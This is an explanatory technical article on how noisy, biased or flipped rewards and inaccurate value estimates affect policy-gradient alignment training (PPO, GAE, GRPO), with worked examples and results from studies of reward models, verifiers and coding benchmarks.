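# Noisy rewards and value regression in reward-based alignment training

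## Reward, policy gradient, advantage and value function

Reward-based alignment training changes how a language model behaves by scoring its answers. After pretraining on internet text, a model only continues the text it receives. To turn it into an assistant that follows instructions or works through a mathematics problem, developers let it write answers to many prompts, give each answer a numerical score, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT and takes its scores from a network trained to imitate human preferences. A later form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses an automatic check instead, and developers used it to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

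The score is the reward. Many of the training algorithms also rely on a separate network that predicts the reward while an answer is still unfinished. Developers fit this network by regression on observed outcomes. Rewards are often wrong and the predictions are often inaccurate, and either problem can push the model towards worse answers.

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, where an agent typically acts, changes its environment, and receives a reward at each step. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language-model case is simpler, because prompts come from a fixed dataset, an answer does not determine the next prompt, and one score usually covers the whole answer. The model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. It writes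 an answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

### Where rewards come from

No formula measures qualities such as helpfulness or tone, so developers collect comparisons. Annotators read several answers to the same prompt and choose between them or rank them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model behind the standard RLHF recipe, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking yields pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and developers train a reward model on these pairs to score answers. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y).

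The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden strength and sets the probability of preferring one answer to another equal to its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of scores, this becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the dataset, where y_c is the answer the annotator chose and y_r the one they rejected. Only differences matter here. Adding ten to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave each preference probability, and hence the loss, exactly as it was, so the data do not determine where zero lies.

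When answers are either right or wrong, a verifier can replace the reward model. For a mathematics prompt, the verifier is a short program that extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. For a programming prompt, the verifier runs the code against unit tests, which are pairs of inputs and expected outputs. A pass usually gets a reward of 1 and a failure 0, though some set-ups give partial credit for passing some tests.

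Both kinds of score are proxy rewards, which training uses in place of the true reward, the score an answer deserves. This is true even of scores from verifiers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests never cover every case.

### The training objective

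Maximising a proxy without restraint invites trouble, since the policy can drift to strange answers that score well for no good reason. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x)),

with prompts x drawn from the dataset and answers y drawn from the policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point and a small β leaves it freer to chase reward. Many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off altogether, according to Lambert.

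We can include the penalty in the score by defining R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The objective is then the expected value of R.

### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y).

Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many answers. The way round it is the identity ∇π = π ∇log π, which follows from the chain rule. Treating R as a fixed number for each answer,

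∇J = Σ_y R(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is an average over answers that the policy itself writes, so a sample of answers gives an estimate of it. Each ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes the answer y more probable, and the reward sets how far to move along it. (R does depend on θ when it includes the KL penalty, but the extra term this produces is −β E[∇log π], which is zero for a reason given just below.)

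The policy gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy. If every answer to a prompt scores between 10 and 11, each sampled answer's contribution strongly raises its probability, whether the answer is good or bad. The effect of the small differences in score becomes clear only after averaging over a great many samples.

### Baselines

The remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from the reward before multiplying. As long as b does not depend on which answer the policy happened to sample, the expected gradient stays the same:

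E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ_y π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b ∇Σ_y π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because the action probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz et al., 2015) proves this more generally for sequences of actions, where the baseline for an action may depend on everything that came before it.

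The noise does change. Write g for ∇log π(y | x). Since the mean is fixed, the variance rises and falls with E[(R − b)² ‖g‖²], a quadratic in b whose lowest point is at

b* = E[‖g‖² R] / E[‖g‖²].

The baseline b* is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with large gradients. When the size of the gradient is only weakly related to the reward, b* is close to the plain expected reward, which is why the expected reward is the standard choice. The expected reward isn't always the best baseline, and in small cases it can be worse than using none.

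### Value function and advantage

A single baseline for the whole answer gives every token the same advantage. In a long derivation with one fatal error, the correct steps would receive the same penalty as the error. Distinguishing them requires an estimate of the expected reward at each point in the answer.

Call the prompt plus the first few tokens of an answer a state, s_t, and the next token an action, a_t. The value function V(s_t) is the expected total reward from that state onwards if the policy completes the answer in its usual way. The action value Q(s_t, a_t) is the same expectation once the next token is a_t. Their difference is the advantage:

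A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t).

The advantage is easy to interpret for text because adding a token to a state leads to exactly one new state. It equals r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), where r_t is any reward that arrives at that token. For example, ignoring the KL penalty, if a half-finished solution leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and the next token is a wrong sign that cuts the chance to 10%, that token's advantage is −0.5. A token that doesn't change the chance has an advantage of zero.

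Schulman and colleagues note that using the advantage as the multiplier in the policy gradient gives almost the lowest possible variance. But the advantage depends on the true value function, which is unknown. Some algorithms estimate it with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt, while others train a value model, also called the critic, to predict it.

### One step of PPO

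Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind the early successes of RLHF, requires a policy, a reference policy, a source of rewards and a value model. The value model is typically as large as the policy.

A training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates answers, and the reward model or verifier scores them. Each token's reward is the negative of its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. The value model then predicts a value V at every token position in each answer.

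From these numbers the algorithm estimates an advantage for each token. The building block is the temporal-difference residual,

δ_t = r_t + γ V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

which measures how far the prospects of the answer rose or fell at that token, by the value model's own reckoning. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and in language-model training it is usually 1. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, adds up the residuals from the current token onwards with shrinking weights:

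Â_t = δ_t + (γλ) δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² δ_{t+2} + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the value model. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward received minus V(s_t). The value model is then only a baseline, so its errors cannot bias the gradient, but the estimate keeps all the randomness of the rest of the answer. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, which is much less noisy but correct only if the value model is correct. In experiments with simulated walking robots, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between 0.9 and 0.99, and found the bias at λ = 0 excessive. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so this range is weak evidence about language models, although Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for them too.

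With the default values γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a residual 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.006 in a token's advantage estimate. In a long answer, the final score therefore has almost no direct effect on the early tokens and affects them mainly through the value model's learned predictions.

The last part of the step is the update. PPO often takes several gradient steps on one batch, and after the first of them the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. The algorithm tracks this with the ratio ρ_t, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises the average over tokens of

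min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t).

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε often set to 0.2. At that setting, a token with a positive advantage contributes no further gradient on that batch once it has become more than 20% more probable, and neither does a token with a negative advantage once it has become more than 20% less probable. With a single gradient step per batch, which is common for language models, the ratio is still 1 and clipping has no effect.

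Training also updates the value model, usually by minimizing squared error against the returns. Schulman and colleagues compute advantages with the value model as it was before this update, because a value model that had already overfitted the batch could make every residual zero and leave no signal for updating the policy.

### A prompt with two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers and there is no KL penalty. Answer A is wrong and gets reward 0, and the policy gives it with probability 0.7. Answer B is right and gets reward 1, and the policy gives it with probability 0.3.

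The expected reward, which is also the value of the prompt, is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The advantage of A is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and the advantage of B is 1 − 0.3 = +0.7. A language model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits. In the simplest case, where each answer has its own logit, the update changes that logit in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Shang and colleagues use this rule in their analysis. The product is 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21 for A and 0.3 × 0.7 = +0.21 for B. With a learning rate of 1, the update lowers the probability of A, the wrong answer, and raises the probability of B, the right one, from 0.30 to about 0.39.

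This is the exact gradient. Training estimates it from samples, and a baseline reduces the variance of that estimate. Without a baseline, a sample of A contributes 0 to the gradient on B's logit and a sample of B contributes 0.7. With a baseline of 0.3, they contribute 0.09 and 0.49. The average is 0.21 in both cases, but the variance falls from 0.103 to 0.034.

| Rewards for A and B | Variance without a baseline | Variance with the expected reward as baseline |
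|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.103 | 0.034 |
| 10 and 11 | 24.0 | 0.034 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.019 | 0.034 |

In the middle row, both rewards are ten points higher. This shift doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, and subtracting the baseline removes it completely. The bottom row shows the case mentioned earlier, where the likelier answer is the right one. The ideal baseline there is 0.3, and the expected reward of 0.7 is so far above it that using no baseline would give a less noisy gradient estimate.

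Error can enter this calculation through the reward. If a faulty verifier swaps the two rewards, A's advantage becomes +0.3 and B's becomes −0.7, so the update raises A's logit by 0.21 and lowers B's by the same amount. Using more samples only makes the update point more reliably in the wrong direction.

Error can also enter through the value estimate, where the harm it does depends on λ. Suppose each answer has two tokens, the first token determines which answer it is, and the value model is right everywhere except after the first token of B, where it predicts 0.2 instead of 1. At λ = 1 the mistake has no effect on the first token, and the expected push on B is still 0.21. At λ = 0 the first token of B gets an advantage of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, against −0.3 for A, and the push shrinks to 0.042, a fifth of what it should be. If the value model had predicted a higher value after the first token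 of A than after the first token of B, the push at λ = 0 would have changed sign. At λ = 0.95 the push is about 0.20, which is close to the full amount only because the true reward is one token away.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) stress in *VRPO*, a paper on value models under noisy supervision, that an error in r_t directly enters the advantage through δ_t. A standard value model also learns from the same faulty rewards, so a wrong score can make its predictions wrong too, which distorts the update a second time when PPO subtracts the prediction from the score.

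## Noise, bias and miscalibration in rewards

A score can be wrong in several ways, some of them harmless. Here r*(x, y) is the true reward and r(x, y) is the proxy. Four kinds of error account for most of the gap between them.

Zero-mean noise changes each time the scorer runs and averages to zero over many runs. For example, if developers sample essay grades out of ten from a language model, an essay that deserves a 7 may get a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next.

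Random flips affect marks that can only be right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describe them with two rates. The false-positive rate ρ₊ is the share of wrong answers that get a 1, and the false-negative rate ρ₋ is the share of right answers that get a 0. If a flip depends only on whether the answer is right, the average mark is

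E[r | r*] = ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) r*.

Flips do not average to zero, because an error can only lower the reward for a right answer and only raise the reward for a wrong one. If a checker passes 10% of wrong answers (ρ₊ = 0.1) and fails 20% of right ones (ρ₋ = 0.2), right answers average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is Youden's index, J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

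Systematic bias is error in the reward that depends on some property of the answer other than its quality. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such properties by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, and the double asterisks that produce bold text. A reward model with a length bias gives a padded answer a higher score than a concise one of the same quality.

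Miscalibration is an error of scale or offset. The order of the answers may be right, but the numbers are not.

The table compares the four using a long, wrong answer A that should score 0 and a short, right answer B that should score 1. The flips occur at the rates just given, the length bias adds 1.2 to A's score, and the miscalibrated scorer doubles every score and adds 5.

| Error | A and B, first scoring | A and B, second scoring | Average over many scorings |
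|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | 0.3 and 0.6 | −0.4 and 1.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Random flips | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Length bias | 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 and 1 | 1.2 and 1 |
| Miscalibration | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 | 5 and 7 |

### Redrawn errors and fixed errors

Averaging repeated scores reduces only errors that are independent between scorings. If the noise in one score has standard deviation s, the noise in the mean of n scores has standard deviation s/√n, so 16 scorings cut it to a quarter. Training does some of this averaging even without repeated scoring, because similar answers come up at many steps and each gets a new error.

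A trained reward model normally has no such randomness. It is a fixed function, so it gives the same answer the same score every time. Its mistakes may have arisen by chance, from which comparisons the annotators happened to make or the order in which training used them, but both were settled before the policy's training started. A wrong answer key also produces consistent errors. If the key lists 12 and the right answer is 14, every correct solution gets 0 and every solution that arrives at 12 gets 1 for as long as the prompt stays in the dataset, so sampling more answers to that prompt repeats the mistake.

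In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) simulated a case with three possible answers. In each of 1,000 repetitions, they drew one noisy estimate of each answer's reward, with the most noise on the worst answer, fitted a policy to the estimates, and computed the policy's true expected reward. The policy did worse than choosing among the answers at random in 39% of repetitions. The noise had a mean of zero across repetitions, but each policy was fitted to a single draw.

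Rule-based checkers also make systematic errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a probability problem whose answer key says 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is the same number, but an exact-match checker rejected it and would do so every time. The formula for random flips therefore describes such a checker only on average, over many prompts and answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of how much the errors cluster by prompt. Across eight answers to the same prompt, checker failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53, so about half of the variation in failures lay between prompts. Part of that may reflect how hard the prompts were.

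### Errors that cancel

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so preference data never fix a per-prompt offset b(x). Two reward models can therefore fit the same comparisons equally well and still give very different scores. The offset does not affect which policy is best, since it adds the same amount to every policy's expected reward, and a per-prompt baseline removes it from the update.

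The baseline must be computed per prompt to remove a prompt's offset b(x). Suppose training instead subtracts the average score of a batch of different prompts, and one prompt has an offset 5 points above the others. All its answers, good and bad, then get an extra 5 points of advantage. The expected gradient is still correct, but the offset adds noise to it. A value model can also remove the offset, but it must first learn b(x) for each prompt, even though b(x) is unrelated to answer quality.

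Errors of scale cancel less completely. If c is a positive number,

E[c · r] − β KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) KL),

and the same policy maximises both sides. Multiplying the rewards by c therefore has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. A reward scale that is twice too large halves the KL penalty: a developer who sets β to 0.05 gets the policy that 0.025 would have given with correct rewards. The factor c at the front also multiplies the gradient, which a smaller learning rate can offset. Without a KL penalty, this change in step size is the only effect.

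Unlike the offset, the scale affects preference data. Doubling a reward gap of two points raises the predicted preference from 0.88 to 0.98. But the fitted scale depends on the annotators as well as the answers. If they choose carelessly, their preference rates drift towards one half and the fitted reward gaps shrink. A value of β that worked with one reward model may therefore be too high or too low for another.

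Neither result covers a reward model that stretches the gaps between rewards unevenly. Suppose three equally likely answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 10, which preserves their order. With the true rewards, the average is 1, so the middle answer has an advantage of zero and the update doesn't push its probability up or down. With the reward model's scores, the average is 3.67, so the middle answer has an advantage of −2.67 and training lowers its probability. Some methods avoid this by replacing each score with its quantile among sampled answers.

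### How accurate reward models are

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of the benchmark's six domains, a reward model scores four answers to each prompt and passes if it gives the single correct answer the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 over all six domains. It scored 98.4% on picking the on-topic answer, 96.7% on choosing the right response to safety prompts, 84.6% on factual accuracy, 77.6% on mathematics, and 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

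The sixth domain, called Ties, tests the spacing of scores as well as their order. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven right answers. A good reward model scores all seven above any wrong answer, with a wider gap between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. Otherwise, training would put more pressure on choosing between red and green than on being correct. The Skywork model scored 81.2 on Ties, and the best of the leading models scored 90.6.

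These scores only loosely predict the results of training. Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same starting policy with 17 reward models, and those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of similar quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy. This may be because the benchmark's answers come from many different models, whereas in training the reward model scores the policy's own answers.

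Benchmark accuracy also doesn't show how much of a score is due to chance in the reward model's training. For *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons and compared their scores for the same answers. The variance across the ten models ranged from about 3 to 14, and the median was above 3 on each of four test sets. A variance of 3 is a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that leads by 1.7 points has an 85% chance of being preferred.

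Some of that spread could be harmless offset. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also looked at the gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers, where an offset cancels, and found that the gap also varied across models. The size of this variation is harder to interpret because all ten models share one Gemma-2B network, which the researchers partly trained and then froze, and differ only in the last layer. Ten full training runs might produce more variation, since their networks would differ as well, or less, if some of the spread comes from random starting values that the short training of the last layer never removed.

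Banerjee and Gopalan also proposed a training rule that increases the KL penalty on answers whose scores vary more across the ten models, so that uncertain scores move the policy less. In a test on GPT-2, a small, older model, the rule reduced the variance between repeated runs from 0.06 with ordinary PPO to 0.012. But it also lowered the average reward, measured by a larger reward model, from 0.34 to 0.22, while the reference policy scored 0.19.

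A reward model's overall accuracy can be stable across training runs even when its accuracy on a single benchmark subset is not. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes training a reward model five times with different random seeds. The RewardBench 2 score varied by about 0.011 overall but by 0.072 on one subset.

Systematic biases also persist in the best current models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the Skywork model that still led RewardBench 2. To test for length bias, they used a language model to answer school mathematics questions with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a right answer of about 171, and a padded version of the right answer of about 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer was padded. The oldest of the five favoured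 the padded version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded right one.

Correcting for length bias risks overcorrection because people sometimes want the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward, but both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

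Fein and colleagues found other biases. The reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer opened with an admission of uncertainty. On questions they otherwise got right, the models favored a wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases when the user's message suggested it.

### How often automatic graders err

Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers seldom reward wrong answers, but they do reject some right ones. Gupta and Joshi report average recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts, of 0.86 to 0.93 on mathematics. Recall falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general-science questions, and *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) links this drop to more varied answer formats. Settings also matter, as four configurations of widely used checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of a set of answers mathematically identical to the key.

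Error rates are easy to misread because studies use different denominators. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *TinyV* (2025) that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Most of these were rejected because they differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, can be very different. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, 38.5% corresponds to a false-negative rate of 7% for a policy that is right 90% of the time and 63% for one that is right half the time.

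Language models used as judges tend to be too lenient. On 500 mathematics problems, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 52 false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, against 81 false negatives and 168 false positives for a language-model judge. Those 168 are 33.6% of all the problems, and the false-positive rate is higher because it is a share of wrong answers only. Gupta and Joshi cite an exception, a reward model used as a checker that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones.

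A reference answer can be wrong even when the checker works. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of Text2SQL data, which pairs questions with database queries.

Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 examined unit tests used to evaluate models, a kind of test that developers also use as rewards. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software bugs, chosen after three experts had reviewed each candidate problem. For one of the audits, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the task did not specify. For example, one set of tests imported a function called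 get_annotation, so a correct fix that didn't use that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so their 59.4% fault rate is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500, but the audit did not cover the problems outside the 138. The audit started from problems that a model often failed, so it was also likely to miss tests that are too easy to pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a separate study that searched for such tests. Its automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

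OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 tasks faulty, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 faulty. The faults included overly strict tests, which reject correct work, and tests with low coverage, which pass incomplete fixes. The two groups differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-assisted reviewers named in 4.1%.

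## How wrong rewards change the policy gradient

A wrong score does its harm through the policy gradient, so we can find the harm by putting the error into the formula. Write the proxy reward as r = r* + e, where r* is the true reward and e is the error. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the scorer, so we can leave it out for now. The expected gradient then splits in two:

E[r ∇log π(y | x)] = E[r* ∇log π(y | x)] + E[e ∇log π(y | x)].

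The first term is the gradient that correct rewards would give. The second is the bias, and its size depends on how the errors relate to the answers.

### Noise and bias

Let ē(x, y) be the average error over many scorings of the same answer. The bias in the expected gradient is E[ē(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)], so it depends on the errors only through this average. Zero-mean noise adds no bias because ē = 0 for every answer. An error with the same average for every answer to a prompt also adds no bias, because it acts like a baseline. If ē differs between answers to a prompt, the bias pushes the policy toward the answers that the scorer overrates.

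Zero-mean noise still makes each gradient estimate less reliable. If its standard deviation is s for every answer and training averages over n sampled answers, it adds

s² E[‖∇log π(y | x)‖²] / n

to the variance. In the earlier example with a wrong answer A and a right answer B, the expected push on B's logit was 0.21, and with the baseline its variance from one sample was 0.034. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises that variance to 0.244, so the estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of 0.49, more than twice the push itself. With 16 samples the standard deviation falls to 0.12. Matching the precision of correct rewards takes about seven times as many samples.

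More samples do not correct a biased reward. Under the length bias described earlier, A gets a reward of 1.2 and B gets 1. The expected push on B's logit is now 0.21 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.042, so training makes B, the right answer, less likely. Increasing the number of samples from sixteen to a million only makes the estimate of −0.042 more precise.

Because a trained reward model's scores are fixed, all of its error is part of ē. Some of that error may still do little damage. The policy uses the same weights for every answer, so one gradient step can make thousands of answers longer or more polite at once. Errors with no pattern across those answers partly cancel, while errors that correlate with length add up.

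### Flipped marks

When a checker flips right-or-wrong marks at random, the average mark is ρ₊ + J r*, where ρ₊ is the false-positive rate and J is Youden's index. Substituting this into the gradient gives

E[r ∇log π] = ρ₊ E[∇log π] + J E[r* ∇log π] = J E[r* ∇log π],

because E[∇log π] is zero. Flips shrink the expected reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to J, and they shrink the gradient by the same factor without turning it. For the earlier checker, with a false-positive rate of 0.1, a false-negative rate of 0.2 and so J = 0.7, the push on B's logit falls from 0.21 to 0.147.

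Random flips therefore act like a lower learning rate. Corrections that divide by J restore the length of the gradient but also amplify its random variation.

### Standardised rewards and hard prompts

Many reasoning models train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used for R1. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The variant Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the result above applies to it directly. In GRPO, flips also change the standard deviation, so the division changes their effect.

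Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The checker passes a share q = ρ₊ + Jp of the answers, so the observed rewards have a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the standardised gap between right and wrong answers is

J / √(q(1 − q)),

compared with 1/√(p(1 − p)) when every mark is correct. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the same shrinkage independently. Both formulas treat the group as large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the true ones.

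At a success rate of 25%, the gap with correct marks is 1/√(0.25 × 0.75) = 2.31. With the error rates above, the checker passes 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 27.5% of answers, and the gap falls to 0.7/√(0.275 × 0.725) = 1.57. Right answers that pass make up 0.8 × 25% = 20% of all answers, or 73% of those that pass. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate | Gap with correct marks | Gap with flipped marks | Share of rewarded answers that are right |
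|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.3 | 7% |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 25% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.6 | 99% |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.7 | 99.9% |

On a hard prompt with correct marks, rewards are rare and their standard deviation is small, so dividing by it gives each success a large advantage. False positives raise the standard deviation, which shrinks the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers. At a 1% success rate, if the checker rewards 8 of the 10 right answers and 99 of the 990 wrong ones in every 1,000, the standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.31 and the gap falls to 23% of its original size. False negatives shrink the gap in a similar way on very easy prompts, but the policy has little left to learn there.

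Small groups make this worse. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. If the rewards are correct, all eight in such a group are equal and the group contributes no gradient. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, 57% of these groups contain at least one false positive. If there is only one, that wrong answer gets all of the positive advantage. Over many groups, the errors are spread evenly across the wrong answers and the average gradient is still correct, but any single update on a hard prompt is mostly error.

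J weights false positives and false negatives equally, but their effects differ greatly on hard prompts. A checker with ρ₋ = 0.3 and no false positives has J = 0.7. At a 1% success rate, its standardised gap is 8.4 and every answer it rewards is right. A checker with ρ₊ = 0.3 and no false negatives also has J = 0.7, but at the same success rate its gap is 1.5 and only 3% of the answers it rewards are right.

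### Speed and outcome

Rad and colleagues ask what happens when training repeats this update many times. They treat each prompt as a choice among a limited number of solution types, some right and some wrong. The checker accepts every right type at one rate and every wrong type at another. In the simplest case, with one type of each, the success rate changes as

dp/dt = η · J/√(q(1 − q)) · [p(1 − p)]²,

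where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) comes from sampling, since the policy learns from a contrast between right and wrong answers and needs to produce both. The other arises because a change in a logit has less effect on a probability that is already close to 0 or 1. With more types the equation gains another positive factor, which depends on how concentrated the policy is on a few of them.

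Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction in which p moves. If J is positive, p rises towards 1; if J is negative, it falls towards 0; and if J is zero, it moves only through the randomness of sampling. Any checker that is better than chance therefore leads to the same end point as a perfect one, but more slowly, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". The exception is a policy that never produces a right answer, because it has none to reinforce.

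As a rule of thumb, they suggest that training with J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. This is exact for Dr. GRPO, where the speed is proportional to J. In GRPO, the delay also depends on the prompt's difficulty. Solving the equation with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2 shows that going from 25% to 50% success takes 1.4 times as long as with correct marks, close to 1/0.7, while going from 1% to 50% takes 2.6 times as long.

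### The code-generation experiment

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with 10,239 Python problems for training and 594 for validation. They ran each program against unit tests, then randomly flipped the results at chosen rates. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

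| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. The claim about the final outcome is harder to judge because all the runs stopped after the same number of steps. The run at J = 0.7 achieved 73% of the gain from correct marks, which could mean that it was improving more slowly toward the same final level or that its final level would be lower. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the curves would end.

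In the two rows at J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The formula for the standardised gap explains this better than the prediction Rad and colleagues connect it with. At a success rate of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The order reverses above a success rate of 50%, but these runs stayed far below that. Rad and colleagues predict that, late in training, the error rate falls in proportion to 1/t² if the checker makes no false negatives and 1/t if it makes some, which implies that the run with only false positives should have done better.

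Other evidence on the two kinds of error is mixed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a grid of code-training runs with different error rates. With a false-negative rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, the highest average test reward was 0.896, and swapping the rates lowered it to 0.878. With rates of 0.3 and 0.05, swapping made almost no difference (0.900 and 0.905). The runs used a single random seed, and the paper warns against concluding from them that one kind of error is generally preferable.

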